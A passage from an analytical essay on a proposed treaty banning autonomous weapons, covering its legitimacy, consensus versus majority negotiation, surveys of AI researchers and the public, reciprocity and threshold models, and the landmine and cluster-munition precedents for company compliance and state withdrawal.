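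A new ban would have no such history, but its drafters could connect it to older rules. Campaigners already cite the Martens Clause of 1899, under which "principles of humanity" apply where no treaty covers a case. Negotiating the ban under the UN would also help it seem legitimate. Such symbols probably matter less to a start-up than to a foreign ministry, though, and a start-up's directors might take a letter from the export licensing office more seriously than a signing ceremony.

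**Coherence** means that a rule treats similar cases alike and fits the principles behind other rules. Franck's example of incoherence is a plan to forgive the debts of poor countries whose names begin with A to M. Exceptions are acceptable if they follow from a principle, as when trade rules give the poorest countries special access to markets.

A ban on autonomous weapons that target people would fit well with the Mine Ban Convention, since an anti-personnel mine also attacks whoever sets it off. It could still allow a ship's automatic guns to shoot down missiles, because those guns would not be targeting people. A clause letting states keep the autonomous weapons they already had would be much harder to defend. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which recognises five nuclear-armed states and forbids its other parties to acquire nuclear weapons, has drawn criticism for similar unequal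 treatment for decades.

A different inconsistency might bother engineers. The ban would prohibit a drone that chooses its own target but allow software that recommends hundreds of targets to an officer who approves each one in seconds. *Towards Multilateral Policy on Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Blanchard and Goussac, 2025) recommends that governments consider the risks common to both kinds of system when they make policy. If negotiators ignored the software, people who worked on both might see the ban as arbitrary.

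A rule has **adherence** if it was made under the community's accepted rules for making rules. A national law has it if the legislature passed it as the constitution requires. A treaty has it if states consented, because international law already requires states to keep their agreements.

A treaty negotiated in the CCW and one negotiated by forty governments outside the UN would be equally valid between their parties, so there is little reason to prefer either for the sake of adherence. The national statute implementing the treaty matters more to a company, because executives who think little of the UN may still accept a law that their own parliament debated and passed.

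Franck's list helps identify a rule's weaknesses but does not predict how much anyone will comply. He offers no way to weigh the four qualities against each other, and his evidence is mainly examples. The list also leaves out whether a rule's results are just, which he treats as a separate part of fairness.

### The case for consensus

Blanchard and Goussac's report for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) provides the best evidence of how diplomats judge legitimacy in the talks on autonomous weapons. It draws on confidential interviews with officials from all the UN's regional groups and with people outside government. The interviewees linked legitimacy mainly to how many states supported a process and to the authority of the body running it. They also linked it to expertise, which was one reason many of them valued the CCW's expert group.

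Some officials thought a text adopted by consensus was more legitimate than one adopted by vote, especially if some states had voted against it. They worried that majority votes in the General Assembly could give a false impression of global agreement. In December 2024, for example, 166 states voted for a resolution on autonomous weapons that arranged consultations. A government could vote for it without wanting a treaty.

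Many interviewees also stressed the importance of support from the states most likely to develop and use the weapons, naming China, India, Russia and the United States. A ban that restrains only states with no such weapons prevents few attacks, and the companies building them mostly work for the governments that stayed out. The best argument for the CCW is that the military powers take part in it. If they accept a text, their defence ministries will find it hard to dismiss as a foreign campaigner's project.

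A government that helped write a rule may also find it easier to explain that rule to its armed forces. The SIPRI interviewees wanted the military powers to support a text in some form, even if only by not blocking it.

Some interviewees thought even a weak agreement was worth having as a step towards a stronger one. Others feared that reluctant governments would use a weak agreement to claim they had done enough.

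### The case for a majority treaty

The CCW's Review Conference in November 2026 shows what can be lost when decisions require consensus. The majority's proposal for a binding protocol was in trouble well before the final night. According to Løvold, by Thursday evening delegates had put every operative part in square brackets, which mark wording not yet agreed. One sentence now suggested that the future instrument would mostly "clarify" or "codify" existing law.

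The strongest argument for a majority treaty is that letting one government overrule a hundred is not obviously fair. Tyler's respondents wanted a chance to state their case to neutral authorities, but in the CCW any state with an interest in the outcome can veto it. Some SIPRI interviewees thought repeated deadlock might be undermining the forum's legitimacy. Others objected to giving the military powers so much influence over the laws of war when, in their view, those powers had a poor record of following them.

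Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) says 130 countries have expressed support for a binding instrument. It argues that willing states should go ahead even if others refuse. Those states have at least three ways to do so.

| Route | Who can block it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A conference under Article 8 of the CCW | Nobody, once a majority of the parties agrees to hold it | The veto may return when the conference adopts a text |
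| A treaty conference set up by the UN General Assembly | A majority of the states voting | Military powers may stay away |
| A separate process, like those on landmines and cluster munitions | Nobody outside the group | Many officials distrust rules made outside the UN |

Article 8 may only postpone the veto rather than avoid it. Any party can propose a new protocol, and if at least 65 parties agree, the UN must call a conference open to all states. But the conference would adopt protocols in the same manner as the convention itself, which states adopted by consensus in 1980. Russia could therefore argue that it still had a veto over the text.

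The General Assembly has overcome a veto before. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked the Arms Trade Treaty at a conference that required consensus. Within a week the treaty's supporters took the text to the Assembly, which adopted it by 154 votes to 3. Russia, China and India abstained.

The 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons is a less encouraging precedent. It won 122 votes at a conference the General Assembly had set up, but no nuclear-armed state took part or has joined since. Some of the SIPRI interviewees supported a similar approach to autonomous weapons, while others thought the nuclear treaty's supporters had moved too fast and ignored other states' interests.

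The interviewees generally considered a process outside the UN undesirable until states had tried every option within it. Blanchard and Goussac published these findings in September 2025, before the November conference failed to agree on negotiations. Some governments may now feel they have tried long enough, while others can say the expert group should have until the end of 2028.

A majority treaty is the better choice if the aim is a clear ban that willing states can put into national law soon. For companies, however, which states joined would matter more than how many. A hundred parties with few arms manufacturers among them would restrict fewer companies than a much smaller group that included Germany, France, South Korea and Turkey. Supporters should therefore try hard to win over the governments between the two camps, such as Germany, even if this means accepting a narrower ban.

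### Whose opinion counts in a company

A company's executives, investors and engineers can disagree about whether a ban is legitimate. Executives decide which contracts to seek, and they may accept a ban more readily if it also binds their competitors. Investors can sell their shares or refuse to invest more, though those who bought into a drone company knew what it made and may be less likely to object. Engineers can refuse the work, leave or report violations, so their opinion matters most where inspectors are least able to find violations themselves.

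An arms company's main customer is usually a defence ministry. According to Blanchard and Goussac, defence ministries tend to stress the military usefulness of autonomous weapons, while foreign ministries give more weight to humanitarian concerns. A manufacturer in a state party might therefore hear from its government that the ban is important, even though the defence ministry that buys its weapons calls it a nuisance.

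An independent developer has no board, shareholders or customer to please, so compliance depends almost entirely on the developer's own opinion of the ban. The volunteer in case D might regard the ban as fair in peacetime and ignore it after an invasion. Armed groups differ because many of them want recognition from other governments.

Industry has had only a small part in the talks. The CCW's expert group admits states, international organisations and non-governmental organisations, but gives companies no formal role of their own. In 2017 the founders of 116 robotics and AI companies, including Elon Musk, wrote to the CCW to warn about autonomous weapons and offer technical advice. In 2023 the General Assembly asked the secretary-general to invite industry's views. But Varella reports that even campaign groups could not attend the informal evening consultations at the March 2026 session.

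The chemical industry had a much larger part in the Chemical Weapons Convention. In 1989 Australia hosted a conference where governments and chemical companies discussed the planned treaty, and American manufacturers later helped to test inspection methods and lobbied the Senate to ratify. This fits Tyler's finding that people care about having a say. The companies also had a commercial reason to support the convention, since it restricts trade in certain chemicals with states that have not joined.

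Negotiators on autonomous weapons could consult companies without letting them write the rules. Engineers could, for example, point out definitions that can't be tested. But manufacturers might use the same meetings to ask for loopholes.

### What AI researchers and staff think

The available surveys suggest that AI specialists object to particular kinds of military work more than to the military itself. *Exploring the Civil-Military Divide over Artificial Intelligence* (2022), by James Ryseff and colleagues at the research organisation RAND, surveyed software engineers in Silicon Valley, graduates of leading computer science departments and employees of defence contractors. All three groups were comfortable with many military uses of AI but differed more over uses that involved lethal force.

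*Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang et al., 2021) surveyed 524 researchers who had published at leading machine-learning conferences. Fifty-eight percent strongly opposed other researchers working on lethal autonomous weapons, compared with 20 percent for military surveillance and 6 percent for logistics.

In a 2020 survey of 160 American AI professionals by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, 38 percent felt positive about working on Pentagon-funded projects, 24 percent felt negative, and the rest were neutral.

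All three surveys predate ChatGPT, and Russia's invasion of Ukraine has probably changed some opinions since. Protest letters are newer evidence but show only what their signatories think. In May 2024 about 200 Google DeepMind employees, roughly 5 percent of its staff, signed a letter urging the company to end its military contracts. The other 95 percent may have disagreed, been afraid to sign or never seen the letter.

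Many academic researchers would probably see a ban on autonomous weapons as legitimate, but far fewer would say the same of a ban on all military AI. Their views are a poor guide to those of engineers at a company that makes attack drones. People who strongly oppose such work are unlikely to apply for it or to stay, so the staff whose cooperation is most needed for a ban to work may be the least sympathetic to it.

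### What the public thinks, and whether illegality matters

The public makes a similar distinction. In January 2026, *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) surveyed 9,000 people in China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, Britain and the United States. Respondents rated six military uses of AI, which differed in whether they involved lethal force and how much a human controlled them. Fully autonomous lethal force had the least support in every country.

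Jungherr and colleagues also found that people who saw AI in general as beneficial were much more likely to support its military use. The belief that machines should never make life-and-death decisions mattered mainly to people's views on fully autonomous lethal force. Unexpectedly, people who saw greater risks in AI supported its military use more, perhaps because they thought their country would need it against its enemies. The public would therefore be more likely to support a treaty that banned autonomous weapons than one that banned all military AI.

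None of this shows whether a treaty would change anyone's mind. Researchers test that with survey experiments, in which they tell a randomly chosen group of respondents that an action violates international law. Because this group is otherwise similar to the rest, a difference in their answers is probably due to that information.

In one such experiment, Geoffrey Wallace asked Americans whether they supported torture to obtain information in the war on terror. He told half of them that torture would violate the country's international commitments. Chilton and Linos report in *Preferences and Compliance with International Law* that this half was roughly 6 percent less likely to support it. Their 2021 review of similar American studies found shifts of 4 to 20 percentage points towards compliance, among men and women and at different education levels. Several studies found large shifts among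 Republicans, which surprised scholars who had assumed that international law appealed mainly to Democrats.

Results from other countries are more mixed. One study found that Indians and Australians responded much like Americans. But in countries where international law is politically divisive, such as Israel and Turkey, the review describes different reactions and some backlash. If many Israelis saw a ban as an attempt to disarm their country, reminding them that it was law might reduce support for it.

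The experiments may also underestimate the effect of law. Most people have already heard that torture is illegal, so even in the group that receives no information, many participants know the law. Fewer people would know about a new treaty on autonomous weapons, so an experiment on that treaty would measure the effect of law more accurately.

Two related studies provide weaker evidence. In *Condemning or Condoning the Perpetrators*, Wallace used surveys from countries with recent wars and found that people who knew the laws of war were less likely to support abuses, particularly of prisoners. This correlation may not be causal, since people who dislike abuses may also be more interested in the law. In *The Laws of War and Public Opinion*, Chilton found qualified support for the idea that the public favours compliance when it expects the enemy to comply too.

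Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* describes an experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China that varied the risk of hitting the wrong target and the type of enemy. People in all four countries responded similarly to information about the risk, while the type of enemy made no significant difference. Arguments about mistakes might therefore persuade people in more countries than arguments about who the enemy is. The experiment did not test whether telling people that the weapons are illegal would also persuade them.

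Even a 20-point shift in a survey does not show that governments or companies would comply. Respondents give up nothing by answering, but to comply, a ministry might have to cancel a weapon and a company might lose its largest contract. Chilton and Linos also doubt that voters care enough about many of these policies for politicians to respond. The public has even less influence over a military drone manufacturer, because ordinary people do not buy its products. Public disapproval would affect the company only if it influenced legislators, investors or the engineers the company hoped to hire.

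## Whether other states and companies follow a ban

The governments least likely to join a ban on autonomous weapons are home to many of the companies that build them. Le Poidevin (2026), in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*, reported that India had joined the United States and Russia in opposing a binding treaty. Diplomats said Washington had formally asked at least six governments for their backing. A treaty without these states could still affect their companies through follow-on adoption, in which states, companies or groups that did not take part at first accept the ban later.

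A state can follow a ban without joining the treaty. The United States has never joined the Mine Ban Convention, but in 2014 President Obama announced that American forces would follow its main rules everywhere except the Korean Peninsula. President Trump cancelled the policy in 2020, and President Biden restored it in 2022. In 2024 Biden agreed to send antipersonnel mines to Ukraine, and in December 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth reportedly ordered the policy reversed again.

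Joining a ban does not guarantee compliance. Yemen, a party to the mine ban convention, admitted in 2013 that mines had been laid on its territory in 2011 in violation of the treaty. But a party must give notice before it leaves and must make private production a crime. A government that follows the rules only as a matter of policy, without joining, usually leaves its companies free to make the weapon for someone else.

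States and companies outside the treaty might follow a ban because they expect their enemies to do the same, because enough other states have joined, because the weapon has become shameful, or because its makers lose customers and investors.

### Reciprocity

Reciprocity means a state keeps a rule because it expects its enemy to keep it too, and expects retaliation if it breaks the rule itself. The Geneva Conventions formally reject reciprocity and require humane treatment "in all circumstances". The Lieber Institute's *Reciprocity Without Retaliation* (2026) argues that expectations of mutual restraint are still central to how states and soldiers think about fairness.

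Morrow (2009), in *The Laws of War as an International Institution*, tested the idea on wars between states from the Boxer Rebellion of 1900 to the Gulf War of 1991. Morrow's team divided each war into pairs of enemies and sorted each side's conduct toward the other into four levels, by how serious and frequent its violations were. They did this for nine issues, including prisoners, civilians, aerial bombing and chemical weapons. In the 947 cases with evidence, compliance was full in 41 percent, high in 32 percent and low in 21 percent, and the side disregarded the rules outright in 6 percent.

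If reciprocity works, the two sides should behave similarly, and they did. Their conduct was at the same level in 580 of 1,066 cases and more than one level apart in only 76. Retaliation also seems to come fast. Morrow estimated that after one side's first violation, the other side had an almost five in six chance of committing one within five days.

Treaties mattered most when both enemies had ratified them. Each side then responded 28 to 162 percent more strongly to the other's violations than in other cases, and full compliance was somewhat more common. Combined compliance was worst when only one side had ratified. An earlier article, *When Do States Follow the Laws of War?* (Morrow 2007), found that democracies that ratified a treaty were more likely to comply with it, while ratification made no difference to how other governments behaved.

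If European democracies accept a ban and Russia does not, the Europeans would probably still show some restraint. But in a war between them and Russia, the treaty would lack the mutual commitment that made the treaties Morrow studied work best.

*Gaming the Laws of War*, Chilton's review of the 2014 book that grew out of this research, illustrates the argument with German prison camps in the Second World War. About 4 percent of captured soldiers from Western powers died in them, compared with 57 percent of captured Soviet soldiers. Germany and the Western powers had all ratified the relevant treaties, but the Soviet Union had not. This example is weaker evidence than the research's statistics, because Nazi racial policy explains the difference in death rates at least as well as ratification does.

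The statistics have limits too. Morrow scored conduct over a whole war, so the data cannot show which act provoked which. Chilton points out that the study omits civil wars, which are now more common than wars between states. Chilton also doubts that a ratification from decades ago reveals much about what a government intends today.

Among the issues Morrow compared, compliance was highest for chemical and biological weapons and lowest for the treatment of civilians. Morrow attributes this to how much individual soldiers can do on their own. A soldier cannot use gas unless a commander issues it, but anyone with a rifle can shoot a civilian. Autonomous drones could resemble either case. If only headquarters can install the targeting software, a government can enforce the ban on its own troops. If an operator can turn on the autonomous mode in a menu, units may break the ban without orders,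 and the enemy may retaliate against what it takes to be government policy.

Retaliation also depends on noticing the violation. Troops under attack often could not tell whether a person or a program had targeted them. An army might therefore retaliate against a drone flown by a human pilot, or fail to respond to an autonomous one.

Reciprocity gives companies little reason to stop building the weapons, because a state needs them to threaten retaliation in kind. Many parties to the Geneva Protocol of 1925 reserved the right to use gas if an enemy used it first, and several kept large stocks for that purpose. A ban on development would be more demanding, since states would have to give up the means of retaliating in kind while an enemy outside the treaty kept its own.

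### Thresholds

A government may want a ban but refuse to be among the first to join. Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, explained this kind of decision using a crowd on the verge of a riot. Each person has a threshold, the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins in. The same reasoning can be applied to ten states with thresholds from 0 to 9, each of which joins a treaty once it has at least that many members:

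1. The state with threshold 0 joins without waiting for anyone.
2. The state with threshold 1 sees one member and joins.
3. The state with threshold 2 sees two members and joins, and the rest follow in order until all ten are in.

If the state with a threshold of 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the first state would still join, but no others would follow, because each would need at least two existing members. The treaty would end up with one member instead of ten, even though the average threshold would rise only from 4.5 to 4.6.

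Granovetter warns that people often misread such outcomes. A newspaper might report that nine of the ten governments had rejected the ban, when two of them would have joined if it had just one more member. If a diplomat persuaded either of the two to join early, the other would see two members and join, and the rest would follow in turn. The ten could also agree to join together, since each would then have nine fellow members, enough to satisfy every threshold.

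A treaty can set a condition for entry into force, so that a state that ratifies is not bound until enough others have ratified too. But drafters can set the condition too high. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 requires ratification by 44 named states and has never entered into force.

The process can also run in reverse. Suppose all ten original states have joined, and each stays only as long as the number of other members is at least its threshold. Then suppose one leaves permanently, perhaps after a change of government.

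| Threshold of the state that leaves first | Thresholds of the states that follow it out | Members left |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | None | 9 |
| 5 | 9, 8, 7 and 6 | 5 |
| 1 | 9 down to 2 | 1 |
| 0 | 9 down to 1 | 0 |

When the state with threshold 0 leaves, the state with threshold 9, which needs nine fellow members to stay, has only eight and leaves too. The state with threshold 8 then has only seven and also leaves, and so on until the treaty has no members. If the most reluctant member leaves instead, the others all stay. In this model, a treaty's supporters should worry most about losing the states that were most willing to join.

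Real governments give some members more weight than others. Poland cares more about what Russia does than about what Fiji does, and perhaps no number of distant members would reassure it. Granovetter allowed for some of this by giving friends more weight. In one example, a person will riot once half the crowd has joined. So far 48 of 100 people have, including 15 of the person's 20 friends. If each friend counts twice, the proportion becomes 63 out of 120, or 52.5 percent, and the person joins in.

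The ten-state example also assumes that every state finds a ban more attractive as membership grows. Some may find it less attractive, because keeping the weapon gives them a greater advantage as more of their rivals disarm. Thresholds can also change suddenly if a neighbour invades. Leaving a ban is usually harder than staying out, since a member may have destroyed its stocks and closed its factories. The model is better at explaining why similar groups of states end up with different levels of membership than at predicting how many would join a particular treaty, because nobody can observe the thresholds in advance.

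### Stigma

A weapon carries a stigma when using or making it damages a government's or company's reputation, whether or not the law forbids it. The political scientist Richard Price, who studied the bans on chemical weapons and landmines in the 1990s, argued that campaigners against mines succeeded partly by attaching their cause to the older rule that armies must distinguish civilians from soldiers. They also reversed the burden of proof, so governments had to explain why they still needed mines.

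Scholars of international norms describe a common pattern in which campaigners first persuade governments one at a time. Once roughly a third of states have accepted the norm, others often follow quickly because they want to belong to the respectable majority, and eventually most people stop arguing about it. By 1930, after more than eighty years of campaigning, only about twenty countries had given women the vote, but nearly fifty more did so over the next twenty years. About sixty states supported a ban on landmines by May 1997, and 122 signed the treaty that December.

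The one-third mark is a rule of thumb, and it matters which states are in the third. France and Britain, which had both produced mines, backed the ban in 1997, and their support probably mattered more than that of states that had never made any. At least half the world's states, by the looser counts, already support or are open to negotiating rules on autonomous weapons, but the main military powers have not followed. Supporting negotiations is also much easier for a government than giving up a weapon.

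A weapons ban can gain support even when great powers oppose it. Petrova argues that the landmine and cluster munitions bans did so partly because of that opposition, as campaign groups and leading smaller states deliberately promoted the new norms. But drones may be harder to stigmatise than mines. Campaigners against mines could show photographs of children who had lost legs long after a war had ended. Many Europeans associate drones with Ukraine's defence against an invasion, and a photograph of a drone strike does not show whether a human chose the target.

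### Markets and finance

A treaty that bans acquisition closes its members' markets to every manufacturer, including foreign ones. It may also make banks and pension funds reluctant to deal with those companies. In 2007, Belgium became the first country to prohibit investment in makers of cluster munitions, and about a dozen others have since restricted it in some way. Norway's government pension fund, one of the largest investors in the world, also excludes companies that make these weapons.

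Investors can influence companies in countries that have not joined a weapons ban. Singapore has joined neither the landmine nor the cluster munitions convention, but in 2015 ST Engineering, a Singaporean company that Norway's fund had excluded, said it no longer made either weapon. In South Korea, also outside both treaties, Hanwha spun off its cluster munitions business into a separate company in 2020. This made Hanwha more acceptable to foreign investors, but the new company kept making the weapons. An investor that wants fewer weapons made would have to check whether production ends or moves to another company.

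A new treaty could change financial rules almost automatically. Certain sustainable investment products in the EU must exclude some weapons, and in 2025 the European Commission moved to define these as weapons banned by treaties that most EU countries have joined. If most EU countries joined a ban on autonomous weapons, regulators could apply the same approach to it, and an American drone company might lose some European investors without any action by Congress. However, those investors may be easy to replace because venture capital is flowing into defence.

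Companies sometimes apply the strictest country's rules to everything they sell, because making two versions costs too much. This is less likely for software, because a manufacturer could sell the same drone everywhere and unlock the autonomous mode only for customers in countries outside the treaty.

### American companies and landmines

Writing for the campaign against autonomous weapons in 2020, Docherty predicted that a treaty would "influence states not party and non-state actors". The landmine record gives this some support for armed groups, since most of the rebels who signed Geneva Call's pledge were fighting in countries that had not joined the landmine convention. But the treaty did not reach these groups by itself, because Geneva Call had to approach them and negotiate.

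American companies provide a test of the prediction because the United States joined neither the landmine nor the cluster munitions convention. In April 1997 Human Rights Watch identified 47 American companies that had helped make antipersonnel mines, their components or their delivery systems, more than twice as many as the Defense Department had acknowledged. It told the companies in a letter that a coalition of more than a hundred groups would publicise their names and call on shareholders to act. Seventeen of the 47 agreed to renounce the work, beginning with Motorola in 1996.

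These promises came before any government had signed the treaty, so the treaty itself cannot have caused them, though people often cite them as evidence of its influence. The public campaign that led to the treaty could have prompted them.

Falling orders are the obvious alternative explanation. Congress had stopped exports of antipersonnel mines in 1992. According to Multinational Monitor, American stockpiles were full and the military was not buying more mines when Human Rights Watch approached the companies. Some companies therefore objected to being on the list. General Electric wrote in January 1997 that it knew of no active contracts connected with mines, but did not say what it would do in future.

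Many of the companies also had little to lose. Most had supplied only parts such as computer chips, according to *Meet the People Who Make Land Mines*. Accudyne, which assembled a substantial portion of the mines, had much more to lose. Accudyne and Alliant, the company that spoke for it, both refused to promise to stay out of the business.

Stigma explains the seventeen companies' pledges better than full stockpiles do. Full stockpiles explain why production stopped, but not why the companies gave up contracts they might have wanted later. Stigma worked best on well-known companies for which mines were a tiny part of the business, and it failed with the specialist. This suggests that a consumer technology company or a chipmaker would be easier to shame into giving up autonomous weapons work than a start-up whose only product is an attack drone.

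The Pentagon's behaviour is stronger evidence for Docherty's prediction. Democracy Now!'s *U.S. Moves Toward Making New Landmines* (August 2005) reported that the Pentagon was moving towards producing antipersonnel mines for the first time since the treaty. One planned system, Spider, was to include an option that let the victim set off the mine. After criticism from campaigners and some members of Congress, the army bought Spider without that option, so a soldier has to fire it, which the convention allows.

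A treaty that the United States had rejected thus seems to have influenced the design of an American weapon. The army may also have been considering its allies, most of which had joined the treaty and could not help use a banned mine. The example is encouraging for a ban on autonomous weapons because the manufacturers kept their contract and the design change put a human back in control.

### Textron and cluster bombs

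In August 2016, six years after the Convention on Cluster Munitions took effect, Textron announced that it would stop making the CBU-105, a cluster bomb that scatters smaller munitions designed to find and hit vehicles. Textron was the last company making cluster munitions in the United States.

Here too, orders had fallen. The American military had not bought the CBU-105 for itself in years, and Textron depended on exports to countries such as India and Saudi Arabia. Neither had joined the convention, so the treaty did not bar them from buying the weapon. But Saudi forces had used it in Yemen, where investigators found unexploded munitions near civilians. In May 2016 the White House reportedly stopped further deliveries to Saudi Arabia. Textron told investors that the political environment had made it hard to get export sales approved.

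Stigma therefore contributed to the fall in orders. The treaty had helped make cluster bombs an embarrassment, which was part of the reason Washington's approval became harder to get. Divestment seems to have mattered less, since Textron went on making cluster bombs for another seven years after Norway's fund excluded it in early 2009.

The American government did not follow Textron, whose exit had ended American production of cluster munitions for a time. In 2017 the Pentagon abandoned a plan to stop using its older, less reliable cluster munitions by the end of 2018. In 2025 it reportedly agreed to buy $210 million worth of new cluster shells from Tomer, an Israeli state-owned arms manufacturer.

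### The states that left

The strongest evidence against a ban's lasting influence comes from states that joined one and later left. In March 2025 the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended leaving the Mine Ban Convention because of the threat from Russia, which had never joined it. Finland announced a similar plan two weeks later. Lithuania's parliament approved withdrawal by 107 votes to none, and Finland's by 157 to 18. The three Baltic states' withdrawals took effect in December 2025, followed by Finland's in January 2026 and Poland's in February.

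Ukraine could not leave the Mine Ban Convention while it was at war. Under Article 20, a state that is at war when its six months' notice expires remains bound until the war ends. In July 2025 Ukraine instead told the UN that it was suspending the convention's operation. Several other parties objected, because the convention has no provision for suspension. In March 2025 Lithuania had become the first state to leave the Convention on Cluster Munitions.

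The withdrawals matter to companies because the treaty binds them only through national law. Once a state has left the treaty, its legislature can legalise production that would have been a crime, and companies can then make the weapons under government contract. Finnish and Lithuanian officials said in July 2025 that they expected domestic production of antipersonnel mines to begin in 2026. That December, Poland announced plans to make them for the first time since the Cold War. The intended manufacturer, Belma, is state-owned and already made anti-tank mines.

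The threshold model partly fits these events. Finland and Poland had joined only in 2012, thirteen years after the convention entered into force, so they were probably among its more reluctant members. Neighbours also left within weeks of each other, as one might expect if states give more weight to their allies' decisions than to those of other states. But all five faced the same threat, so each might have left even if the others had stayed.

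About 160 states remain in the convention, including Norway, which also borders Russia, but most of them face no comparable danger, so staying has been easier for them. The states that left were democracies with functioning courts and a record of compliance, the kind of government in which Morrow found that ratification made a difference. A ban on autonomous weapons would face the same pressure, probably sooner, because armies already regard drones as essential, whereas many had come to regard mines as outdated.

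Negotiators could slow withdrawal by requiring, for example, two years' notice. This would give the government time to reconsider and make companies less willing to invest in a factory before they knew whether the government would withdraw. But states that border a hostile power might then refuse to join.

### When a rival builds the weapon

Public opinion can shift for the same reason. In *Public Opinion and the Politics of the Killer Robots Debate* (2016), the political scientist Michael Horowitz reported two survey experiments with Americans. Earlier polls had found broad opposition to autonomous weapons but asked about them without any context. Horowitz described different circumstances to randomly chosen groups. People supported developing the weapons significantly more if other countries or armed groups were doing so, and supported using them much more if this would protect American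 troops.

Later studies mostly test related questions and do not repeat Horowitz's comparison exactly. Ondřej Rosendorf, Michal Smetana and Marek Vranka found that Americans' attitudes depended heavily on whether they believed autonomous weapons made more mistakes than weapons under human control. That result and the nine-country survey by Jungherr and colleagues fit Horowitz's conclusion that opposition depends on circumstances, but neither directly confirms the effect of a rival's programme.

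If Horowitz is right, stigma would be weakest where a ban most depends on it. A government outside the treaty could win support for its own drones by pointing to a rival's, and a drone company could use the same argument with its engineers and investors. Evidence that rivals were complying might reduce that support, which is one reason to want even imperfect inspections. The parliamentary votes on landmines, which are better evidence of how governments act, support the same conclusion.

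### Would production move abroad?

A company in a state that joined the ban could try to move the work to a state that had not, if moving made commercial sense. Whether its home state could still hold the parent company liable for a foreign subsidiary's work would depend on the treaty's wording and on national law.

The landmine ban is a fairly reassuring precedent. More than fifty countries once produced antipersonnel mines, and by the early 2020s the Landmine Monitor, the annual survey by the campaign to ban landmines, listed only about a dozen as current or potential producers. Most factories in the states that joined the ban closed or switched to other products. But mines were cheap and demand for them was already falling, so few companies had much reason to move abroad to keep making them, whereas demand for military drones is growing.

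Software is also easier to move than a munitions plant. In the 1990s American export rules prevented companies from selling strong encryption abroad. In 1999 the security company RSA got around them by opening an Australian subsidiary, where local programmers wrote the software. A drone manufacturer could likewise keep its airframe factory at home and hire a team in a country outside the ban to write its targeting software.

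Unlike RSA, arms companies depend on their home country's defence ministry for orders, test ranges and security clearances, and another country's ministry may not trust a newcomer with secret work. A European company that moved its targeting team to the United States would need American permission to export what the team built. Start-ups with foreign investors and few fixed assets could move more easily than a company like Rheinmetall.

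More likely, companies in the treaty's member states would give up the work and competitors elsewhere would take the orders. The United States, China, Russia, Israel and Turkey already have large drone industries, so a customer outside the ban would not need a European company to relocate. Tomer's contract with the Pentagon fits this pattern, since Textron did not move its production line to Israel.

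A ban on assistance would have more effect on countries outside the treaty if they relied on its members for components they could not easily get elsewhere. It could, for example, stop a supplier in a member state from selling specialised sensors or chips to a foreign weapons maker. However, many small drones use cheap cameras, motors and processors that are also used in civilian products, and China makes a large share of these parts. A treaty without China would do little to restrict their supply.
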